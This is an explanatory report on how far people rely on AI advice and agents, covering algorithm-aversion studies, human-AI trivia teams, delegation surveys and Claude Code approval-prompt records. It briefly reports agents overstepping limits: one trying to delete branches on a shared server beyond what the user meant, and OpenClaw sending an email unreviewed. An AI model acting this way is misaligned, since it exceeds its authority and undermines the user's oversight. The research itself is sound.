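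*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studies agents in a more practical setting, a simulated market where they act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent looks for, say, a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, and businesses' agents send it proposals. The researchers recorded how often agents accepted the first proposal they received, the second and so on, and found a bias towards the first. They concluded that this bias makes the order in which the market lists businesses critical.

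Agents' tendency to accept the first proposal matters more in a market than in a single purchase. Suppose 1,000 customers' agents each receive proposals from three restaurants, and 80% of them accept whichever comes first while the rest choose the best. If the worst restaurant always replies fastest, it gets 800 customers and the best one gets 200. The best restaurant now has more to gain from replying faster than from improving its food. Its rivals will speed up too, and customers may end up with faster replies but worse food, even though no agent made what its developer would count as an error.

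Researchers who study groups of agents also have to ask who owns them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing models of mixed human and AI populations usually treat the artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together. If ten shops' pricing agents each independently had a one in ten chance of raising prices on a given day, all ten would raise them together once in ten billion days. If one company ran all ten and gave them the same instruction, this would happen about once every ten days.

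## Do people rely on AI too much or too little?

Measuring how an agent behaves, however carefully, doesn't show whether people rely on it too much. Two of the best-known experiments on that question seem to give opposite answers. In one, people abandoned a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the other, people followed identical advice more closely when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

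### Two results that seem to conflict

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people play business school admissions officers. Participants and a statistical model both used information such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class. One group first made 15 forecasts and learned how close each one was, a second saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

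The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentile points on average and the participants' by 27, so people would have earned $1.78 with the model and $1.38 on their own. But people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across the five studies, the model outperformed 83% of the people who saw both its forecasts and their own.

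Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion and attributed it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after similar mistakes. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had neither watched it forecast nor practiced forecasting themselves, and 2.49 among those who had watched it. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 with no experience and 2.47 after practice, but this difference was not statistically significant.

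Some of the lost confidence was justified. In another of the studies, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People with no experience of the task expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right and expected to get about 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6, and people got about 2. After watching the model, people still expected it to do better than they would, with 15 exact ranks to their 9. But among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

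*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured reliance by weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first guess and the advice that the person moves. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Half read that the advice was the average of other people's estimates, and half that it came from an algorithm. Both were true, because the algorithm took the average. The researchers then repeated the comparison with forecasts of songs' places in the charts and predictions of how much a stranger would like a possible date.

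| Task | Participants | Weight of advice "from people" | Weight of advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

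### Why the results differ

The most important difference is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Logg's experiments nobody had. In Dietvorst's, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to human judgement or were indifferent. So people in both sets of experiments seem to have started out well disposed to algorithms, and the aversion appeared with experience. If the same is true of agents, surveys of new and experienced users could produce opposite results for the same product. However, Logg and colleagues cite some evidence against this explanation from 1999, when people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

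Another difference is what people compared the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people doing the airline task to choose a forecaster before anyone had made a forecast. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was themselves. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. This fits the older finding that operators weigh trust in a machine against confidence in their own skill. The comparison can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Dietvorst's studies the alternative was also another person, and watching the model perform still made people less likely to choose it.

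The type of task also seems to matter, but the pattern is less clear. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues describe, people preferred friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to a computer's. But participants in their own research gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting romantic attraction, perhaps because they were judging a stranger's taste, whereas friends know what a person likes.

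Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have since proposed that people want a chance of an exceptionally good forecast. According to Chicago Booth, human forecasts vary more in quality than an algorithm's, and in uncertain tasks people accept a higher risk of a very bad forecast to improve that chance. For example, an algorithm might always miss by 10 points, while a person misses by 2 half the time and by 30 the other half. The person is worse on average, but someone paid only for forecasts within 5 points should choose the person. This could explain some choices that look like aversion to algorithms, but it does not fit the 2015 experiments well, because participants thought the algorithm was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast.

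People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants either that the advice came from one randomly chosen person or that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of 314 people. The ideal weight is about 0.5 for one other person's guess and close to 1 for the combined guess of 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the ideal weight for it. Someone who guessed 150 pounds and saw advice of 170 from the algorithm would on average have moved to about 157, when the ideal was close to 170.

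Experts were harder to influence than ordinary participants. Seventy professionals in US national security made four estimates, two about world politics, and gave little weight to advice from either source. When the algorithm's advice was available, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants, who had listened to it.

### When people and AI do better together

Underuse matters most when the AI is better than the person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of how well people and AI perform together. It compares each combination with the better of the two working alone, which is a high standard. Across 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average. If the better of the two scored 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination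 would score about 67.7. But the combinations did better than people working without AI.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. According to MIT Sloan, combining people and AI was most likely to succeed when people were better than the AI to begin with, or when the task was to create content. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse.

The review is now mainly of historical interest. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few of the experiments can have used anything like a current model. Stronger models should make it harder for a person to improve on the AI's decisions. If an AI is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and a reviewer catches and corrects half of its 100 errors, she does better than the AI alone only if she wrongly overrules it in fewer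 than 50 of the 900 correct cases, or about 5.6%. If the AI is right in 990 cases, she corrects half of the 10 errors and must wrongly overrule it in fewer than 5 of the correct cases, or about 0.5%, which few people can manage. The same arithmetic does not apply to creative work, where a person can add something without finding an error.

But a person can still help a stronger AI if the two are good at different things. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which each team of up to three experienced players had two AI teammates. On one kind of question, the players on their own were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams scored 81.7%, which is higher than the 77.6% that someone would have scored by always knowing which of the two AIs to believe.

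Unlike in the older studies, people here improved on the results of an AI that was better than they were. One reason is that the organisers had the questions written so that the strengths of people and AI would complement each other. Another is that people can often recognise a right answer that they could not have produced. The agents were also weaker than today's. They were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The same players might add much less to a current agent, at least on questions of fact.

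### The same people delegating and taking advice

The tournament is also useful because the same people decided both whether to delegate and whether to adopt an AI's answer. Its 24 matches, with 23 players and 16 AI agents, produced 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions.

Teams could delegate to an AI on questions that a moderator read aloud, with clues that got easier. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt and answer. A wrong interruption could cost the team 5 points, and it shut the whole team out of the question. To avoid this risk, teams could mute an AI, which stopped it from answering by itself for the rest of the game. In one game, a question began with a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

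Teams could take advice from the AIs on questions that the players were able to discuss. The players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw each AI's answer, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Muted AIs still gave answers at this stage, so a team could stop an AI from acting and still use its knowledge.

The players took advice well. According to the published version of the study, they missed correct AI suggestions in 3.7% of opportunities, and wrong ones misled them in 1.5%. They also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, the players picked the right one 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% in later ones.

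The teams did less well at timing their decisions to mute an agent. Gor and colleagues compared each muting with the best possible moment, chosen with full knowledge of the questions and how the AI would behave. Teams muted too late 73% of the time, too early 18% of the time, and at the best moment 9% of the time. The early mutings came about ten questions too soon in a twenty-question game. Teams usually relied on an agent for slightly too long, but sometimes gave up on it far too soon, as Dietvorst's participants did. The researchers estimate that muting still helped eight of the nine teams, and that those eight got 79% of the points that perfect timing would have gained them.

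No team could have known the best moment in advance, so these figures understate how well the players did. The comparison between the two kinds of decision is also rough, because the questions and the penalties differed. But there is good reason to expect delegation to be harder, because a player can check an answer against what she knows, but when deciding whether to mute an AI she has only its record, which is a very small sample after five questions.

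### A wish for control

People may also refuse to delegate because they want to decide for themselves. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one about hiring and one about forecasting. They asked each participant about delegating to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agent performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

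If people had kept the task because they distrusted AI, they should have handed more of it to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may be mostly a preference for making one's own decisions. They recommend that companies that want people to use their algorithms address worries about control as well as trust.

However, overconfidence would produce the same pattern. A participant may hear that the agent does better than people and assume that she is an exception. Another experiment points more towards a desire for control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A very small adjustment can't improve a forecast by much, so people's confidence in their own skill doesn't easily explain its appeal. They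 may value the adjustment because it gives them a say in the result.

If this is right, designers could get people to delegate more by leaving them one or two choices. Someone who won't let an agent book their flight might agree if they could pick the seat. Having that choice would not help them judge when to trust the agent with the task, and it would increase delegation to a bad agent just as much.

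### How earlier tasks affect delegation

Someone can also rely on an agent too much in one task and too little in another. The multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues shows how. Participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. This is a simple form of delegation, although Biswas and colleagues describe it as a choice between accepting the AI's output and acting independently. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every round.

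For example, one person might start the travel task after an image task on which they thought the AI was right 85% of the time, and another after a grammar task on which they thought it was right 45% of the time. Since people carried over 3 to 4 points of every 10-point difference in perceived accuracy, the first person will on average expect the AI to be 12 to 16 points more accurate at travel planning than the second does. If both are equally confident in their own ability, the first is more likely to delegate, even though they are using the same AI for the same task. The AI's true accuracy on the previous task had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for how accurate participants believed it was.

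Participants who were more willing to trust automation in general also gave higher first estimates of the AI's accuracy, by about 8 points for each additional point on a five-point scale of willingness. Users could therefore look well calibrated on average even if half of them delegated too much and half too little.

### Explanations, reflection and confidence scores

One way designers have tried to help people tell good AI advice from bad is to have the AI explain its answers. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, tested this on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

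If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes her accept more of the AI's answers without making her better at spotting the wrong ones, she will still be right about 80% of the time. The same explanation would improve her accuracy if the AI were clearly better than she is, because even indiscriminate reliance would help, and would reduce it if the AI were worse.

The content of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In the trivia tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. The best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and had coherent reasoning. But players' choices were more closely linked to surface features, such as quotations and wording similar to the question's. Gor and colleagues did not vary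 the explanations experimentally, so better agents may simply have written better ones. If quotations do win people over, a company could add them to make wrong answers more persuasive.

A second remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses designs by asking users what they like would probably drop the most useful one. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others.

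People can still rely too much on AI after committing to their own answer first. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 students reasoning questions and had all of them write down an answer and a confidence rating at the start. Two groups then discussed each question with ChatGPT before answering again, and one of these groups also completed a short reflection exercise after the chat. Students who did the exercise accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% in the group that only chatted. Ren reports that the students who did the exercise did not start rejecting advice indiscriminately.

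The result is encouraging, but students still accepted 40% of the wrong recommendations, and they knew they were in a study. Someone who has to reflect on fifty suggestions a day may soon complete the exercise without thinking. Reflection also adds work when the suggestion is correct. If it takes 30 seconds per answer, the AI is wrong once in 50 answers, and reflection helps a person catch an extra quarter of the errors, each additional error caught takes 100 minutes. That is worthwhile for diagnoses but not for restaurant bookings.

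A third remedy is to show how confident the AI is. This helps only if the AI is right more often when its confidence is higher. In the tournament, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. Players said they were following confidence scores in about 2% of decisions, and they were right in only 52.3% of those. That figure is imprecise because it comes from so few decisions, but the scores were also little better than chance more generally when people and AI disagreed.

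Confidence scores from different agents may not be comparable. If one agent reports 90% and is right 60% of the time, while another reports 80% and is right 80% of the time, a user who always trusts the agent with the higher score will do worse than one who picks an agent at random. To make the scores comparable, companies would have to test all their agents on the same questions, adjust the scores, and repeat this whenever a model changed. Even a well-calibrated score may not help a user decide which answers to reject. An AI that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong answers.

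Players paid more attention to whether the two AIs agreed, which they cited in more than half of their decisions. This usually helped, but agreement could also mislead them. When players' wrong answer matched one AI's, they missed correct advice 60.7% of the time. Agents built on the same model may be especially likely to make the same mistake.

All three remedies require an answer to look at. Someone who is about to delegate a task doesn't have one yet, so an explanation or confidence score would have to cover the whole task before the agent starts it. A record of how the agent did on similar tasks would be more useful. But even that may not be enough, since Biswas's participants saw the result of every round and still changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have.

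### What would settle the question

To tell whether people rely on an AI too much or too little, researchers have to know which of its answers were right, as well as how many were accepted. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and two people each accept 80. One accepts exactly the right ones, while the other accepts at random and ends up with about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Their acceptance rates are the same, and they might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire.

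In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional patients each, with 10 correct and 11 deliberately wrong AI recommendations. The clinicians rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they rated the wrong ones as less trustworthy.

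These results look like overreliance partly because of how often the AI was wrong. If the clinicians kept the same habits with an AI that was right 90% of the time, then out of 100 recommendations they would accept 5 wrong ones and reject about 15 correct ones, which would look like underreliance. The two errors would be equally common if the AI was right about 75% of the time. Clinicians would probably change their habits with a better AI, and a wrong treatment may do far more harm than a needless second opinion. But since experimenters choose how often the AI errs, adding up errors across experiments can't show whether people in general rely on AI too much.

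Even knowing whether each answer was right is not quite enough to judge reliance, because a good decision can turn out badly, as with a single flight booking. Researchers would need to know how often the agent gets each case wrong, which they could estimate by running it on the same case many times, and how often people like the participant get that case right without help.

With such a set of cases, researchers could have each participant take advice on some cases and delegate others, then swap the two sets for a second group. They could also vary whether participants had seen the agent fail, and whether the alternative was their own work or a stranger's. This would show how much of the difference between the classic results comes from each of these factors. It would also show whether people are worse at delegating than at taking advice, or only appeared so because of the tournament.

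To separate a wish for control from overconfidence, researchers could also ask participants how likely they and the agent each were to succeed. If a person keeps a task because she wrongly thinks she is better at it than the agent, better information might change her mind. If she rates the agent higher and still keeps the task, researchers could offer her rising amounts of money to hand it over. The first amount she accepts, plus what she expected to gain from the agent's better work, would show how much she values deciding for herself. It would be wrong to count that preference as too little trust in the agent.

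## Do stated attitudes predict what people let agents do?

Experiments in which people hand over real tasks are slow and expensive, so most of what researchers know about public attitudes to AI comes from surveys. Surveys reach far more people, but respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. AI use is common even though many people tell pollsters they don't trust it.

### Using AI without trusting it

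More US adults had used AI for research in March 2026 than a year earlier, but trust in its information hardly changed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37%. Only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% a year earlier in The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence*.

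These answers can be consistent, though a computer scientist at Quinnipiac called the contradiction between them "striking". Another 49% of respondents said they could trust AI "only some of the time", and 27% said "hardly ever". Everyone who had used AI for research could belong to the 70% who trusted it at least some of the time. Someone who thinks a source is right some of the time can sensibly consult it and check what it says.

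*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey, raises the same problem, since 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, using nationally representative sampling. The consultancy KPMG paid for part of the work, but university researchers ran it independently.

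Even if everyone willing to trust AI also used it regularly, at least 20% of people must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Many of them may have been undecided, however. Since 66% used AI regularly and only 35% said they were unwilling to trust it, the overlap between those two groups could be as small as 1% of people. It is probably much larger, but the headline percentages don't show how large.

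Within each survey, people who trust AI more also use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, so trust accounts for about 23% of the variation in use. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked 1,090 US adults how much they trusted information from AI. Among daily users, 80% said they trusted it some or a lot, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used AI in their personal lives. A single survey can't show whether trust leads people to use AI or good experiences with AI lead them to trust it.

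Attitudes therefore roughly predict who uses AI. But "using AI" covers both asking for a recipe and letting an agent run commands on one's computer, so we can learn little about delegation from these surveys.

### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults directly about delegation. They wrote 45 scenarios covering nine areas of life, and each participant rated one from each area. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

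People were most willing to hand over travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37) to AI, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51). Across all areas, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". Personal finance averaged 2.07, but people were divided, with 17% wanting AI to do everything and 19% wanting it to do nothing.

Trust in the agent for the particular task was strongly linked to how much automation people wanted. When trust was one point higher on a five-point scale, people wanted 0.47 points more automation, with other factors held constant. They also wanted more if they liked the idea of AI taking the lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for that task (0.16), or expected to save money (0.07 per point). People who worried that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less.

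Neither concern about privacy nor general attitude to AI made a detectable difference once Wheeler and colleagues had accounted for the other factors, even though people were quite worried about privacy in finance and mental health. This suggests that a question about AI in general adds little once researchers know how much a person trusts an agent with the task at hand. General attitudes could still matter by affecting that trust. If someone who likes AI trusts an agent more with her travel plans and therefore wants it to do more, the analysis counts this as an effect of trust.

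The participants were not typical of the public. All had used AI, 62% had a positive view of it, and more than half used language models at least daily. To answer the question, they also had to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, which removes one of the main reasons for refusing to delegate.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked nearly the same question about work. They surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers were on average positive about automation. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work.

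Shao and colleagues also report that in 45.2% of occupations, "equal partnership" was the level of involvement workers most often desired. But they asked workers how much collaboration a task would *need* for AI and worker to complete it effectively. A worker could answer that a report needs a lot of human help while wishing that it didn't, and it would be a mistake to count that answer as a wish for partnership.

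Shao and colleagues compared workers' stated wishes with use of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26% of its use. That share may be small because those occupations have few workers, or because their workers use other products. The usage data also came from a chatbot, while the workers were asked about agents that could do the whole task. The comparison shows that usage is a poor guide to what workers want, but it doesn't show that individual workers act against their stated wishes.

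### What students thought after an agent had acted

Researchers can get closer to behaviour by having people use an agent and then asking what they think. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students answered several questions about it on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

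| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, although they knew the email went only to a test account. The researchers had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but students were relaxed about it, probably because the agent only told them which file to submit and they could look for themselves.

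Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email as soon as it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a person to review the email. A log of that session would show that the student gave the agent full authority to send, but not that the student, at least afterwards, wanted to keep the final say.

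In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, communication was the area where the largest share of answers, 25%, favoured leaving the entire task to AI. Different people answered different questions in the two studies, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it is easier for people to approve of AI handling their correspondence in general than to watch it write to a specific person, such as their professor.

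The study has several limitations. The students all did the tasks in the same order, and they rated the email task lowest for success as well as for trust, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. They also had to use the agent, so the study measures how people feel about delegation after it has happened. It doesn't show whether the students would have delegated the email if they had been free to write it themselves.

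### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of real work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn these prompts off. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

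The change may not simply reflect complacency, because interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

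The arithmetic supports this. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they are approving every action and 21% when they have turned the prompts off. If they turn the prompts off in 20% of sessions, and sessions are about equally long, the overall rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

If they turn the prompts off in 40% of sessions, it is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

Both figures match Anthropic's, although nobody in the example has started watching the agent more closely in either kind of session. A user can refuse an unwanted action when the prompt appears, but once prompts are off, the user can stop the agent only by interrupting it. The change in settings could therefore explain the entire rise in interruptions, so the rise is only weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users may monitor the agent more actively.

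Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a large sample, 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. When nobody interrupts, researchers can't tell from the records whether the user was reading every line or not watching. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have checked less, or the agent may have needed less correction.

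### Why the records can't show trust

The gradual rise in automatic approval may reflect "a steady accumulation of trust", as Anthropic suggests, but at least three other explanations fit the same records.

One possible reason people turn off approval prompts is convenience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that each message from someone with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. If every action needed approval, the expert would click more than twice as often for each request. She might turn the prompts off to save time, even if she trusted the agent no more than the novice did. This explanation fits records of other agents built on Anthropic's models, in which a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on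 the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Habit can also affect how much people delegate to AI. In an October 2026 video experiment by Chiatti and colleagues, the odds that participants chose to give the AI more control in future rose by about 22% with each successive video, after accounting for trust. That would more than triple the odds between the first video and the seventh. The estimate is imprecise, but participants' stated willingness to delegate seems to have risen without a matching rise in trust. They may have grown used to the AI, learned the task or become tired.

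The rise may also come from changes in who keeps using the agent. For example, 100 new users might include 20 who always turn the prompts off and 80 who never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 are still using the agent at their 750th session, the share who turn the prompts off will have grown from 20% to 43% without anyone changing their behaviour. This is a serious possibility because Anthropic's figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day, which is very unusual. Novices also give up more easily. Among sessions that ran into trouble, people with little knowledge of the task abandoned 19%, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who struggle may well give up on the product too, although these figures only cover giving up on a session.

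Anthropic could follow the same accounts over time, which would remove most of the effect of some users staying while others leave. It still would not know why a user changed the setting, because the records contain no answers to questions about trust. The records also come from one company's product, used mostly for software, where people can often undo a bad change. The students objected to an email that nobody could unsend, which suggests that the same users might keep the prompts on for work that is harder to undo.

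### Weighing the explanations

Vague questions probably explain much of the apparent conflict in the polls. Quinnipiac's summary counted only people who trust AI's information at least most of the time, which put trust in the US at 21%. NORC counted everyone with at least "some" trust, which put it at 50%. The two organisations also polled at different times, but the wording and cut-off could easily account for most of the difference. Other questions measure expectations about AI's effect on society rather than trust in its work. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots had risen from 6% to 11% in two years, while 52% of US adults expected AI to do more harm than good to society over the next decade. A teacher could believe that AI will harm education and still find it excellent at drafting worksheets.

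More specific questions don't close the gap completely, and it can also run the other way. In the video experiment by Chiatti and colleagues, even people with high trust in the AI on a particular task usually chose to keep some control. They may have done so because a mistake would matter, or because they prefer to decide for themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% wanted both a human and an AI to read their medical scans even if the AI had been proved more accurate than a human.

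Growing usefulness is the best explanation of why use of AI can rise while trust in it stays flat. Take 100 people whose trust in AI ranges from 1 to 10, with ten people at each level. If AI is only moderately useful, perhaps only the 40 people at level 7 or above will use it. If it becomes useful enough to attract everyone at level 5 or above, it will have 60 users. Nobody's trust has changed, and users still trust AI more than non-users do, as in the surveys. Pollsters could test this explanation by checking whether average trust among users falls as less trusting people join them, as it does here from 8.5 to 7.5.

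Some evidence supports this explanation. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 65% of people believed AI could provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% considered it safe and ethically sound. Someone who finds AI useful but doubts its safety or ethics has a reason to use it and a reason to distrust it. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% across 17 countries, while use grew quickly. The researchers think this may be because people had learned more about AI's limits. If so, some users became more cautious but kept using AI.

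There is less evidence for social pressure. Half of the employees in the same survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, and Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this may make careless use worse. Two in three employees said they relied on AI output without evaluating it. But the figures don't show that employees who felt pressure used AI more than their colleagues did, or that the pressure caused either the use or the carelessness. More than half avoided revealing when they had used AI for their work, which would be odd if their main aim was to look up to date. Pressure to match colleagues' output would fit better, since workers can respond to it in secret. It would also explain why people who distrust an agent might still let it run unwatched before a deadline.

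Whether stated attitudes predict what people let agents do remains largely open. Wheeler and Chiatti both found that trust in a particular task predicts how much people *say* they would delegate, but in both studies people reported the attitude and the choice on the same form, at about the same time. Anthropic has data on people's behaviour but not on their attitudes.

### Asking and watching the same people

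To find out whether stated attitudes predict what people let agents do, researchers would have to question and observe the same people on the same tasks. They could recruit people who are about to start using an agent and ask how far they would trust it to search files, edit them, send messages and spend money, and which of these it should ask about first. The agent would then record what each person allowed. If someone said the agent should always ask before sending a message but turned off that prompt a week later, the researchers would have a clear example of behavior that differed from a stated attitude, and could ask her why.

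Chiatti and colleagues propose a suitable way to describe the behaviour, but have not yet tried it. They would record how much of a task a person hands over, how the person checks the work, and whether they notice problems and take back control, rather than a single decision to delegate. Two people may both let an agent write a whole report, but one reads the sources and rewrites a paragraph while the other submits it unread. Chiatti and colleagues would ask about trust only occasionally, to avoid disrupting the work. Even occasional questions might make people more careful, so researchers should also compare the behaviour of people who are asked with that of a random group who are not.

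Watching alone would not separate trust from convenience and habit, so the researchers would also need to change some conditions at random:

- **Effort.** Some people could approve actions in batches and others one at a time. If people with the one-at-a-time version turn the prompts off more often but trust the agent no more, convenience is part of the reason.
- **Evidence about the agent.** Some people could see an accurate record of its mistakes. If their trust falls and they turn the prompts back on, trust affects what they allow. If their trust falls and they leave the prompts off, habit or convenience is more likely.
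- **Visibility.** Some employees' managers could see how much they used the agent, while others' could not. A difference in use would be direct evidence of social pressure.

The researchers would need to keep following people who stopped using the agent, or the results would gradually come to describe only enthusiasts. They should also include work outside software, with some actions people can undo and some they can't. A person who lets an agent edit code unwatched but insists on reading every email may be following a consistent rule that a single question about trust in AI would not reveal.

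## Does human approval catch an agent's harmful actions?

When researchers tested whether people would notice and refuse an agent's harmful request, about six in seven of the 1,053 participants approved a clearly dangerous command. People who leave an agent's approval prompts switched on presumably expect to do both.

### How approval prompts are meant to work

An approval prompt, like those in Claude Code, lets a person refuse an action before the agent takes it. Agents need a check of this kind because they can do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

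An approval prompt prevents a harmful action only if the user reads it, works out what the command would do, realises that it goes beyond the task, and refuses. Because nearly every request is harmless, people check less and less, as operators do with any machine that is usually right. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate.

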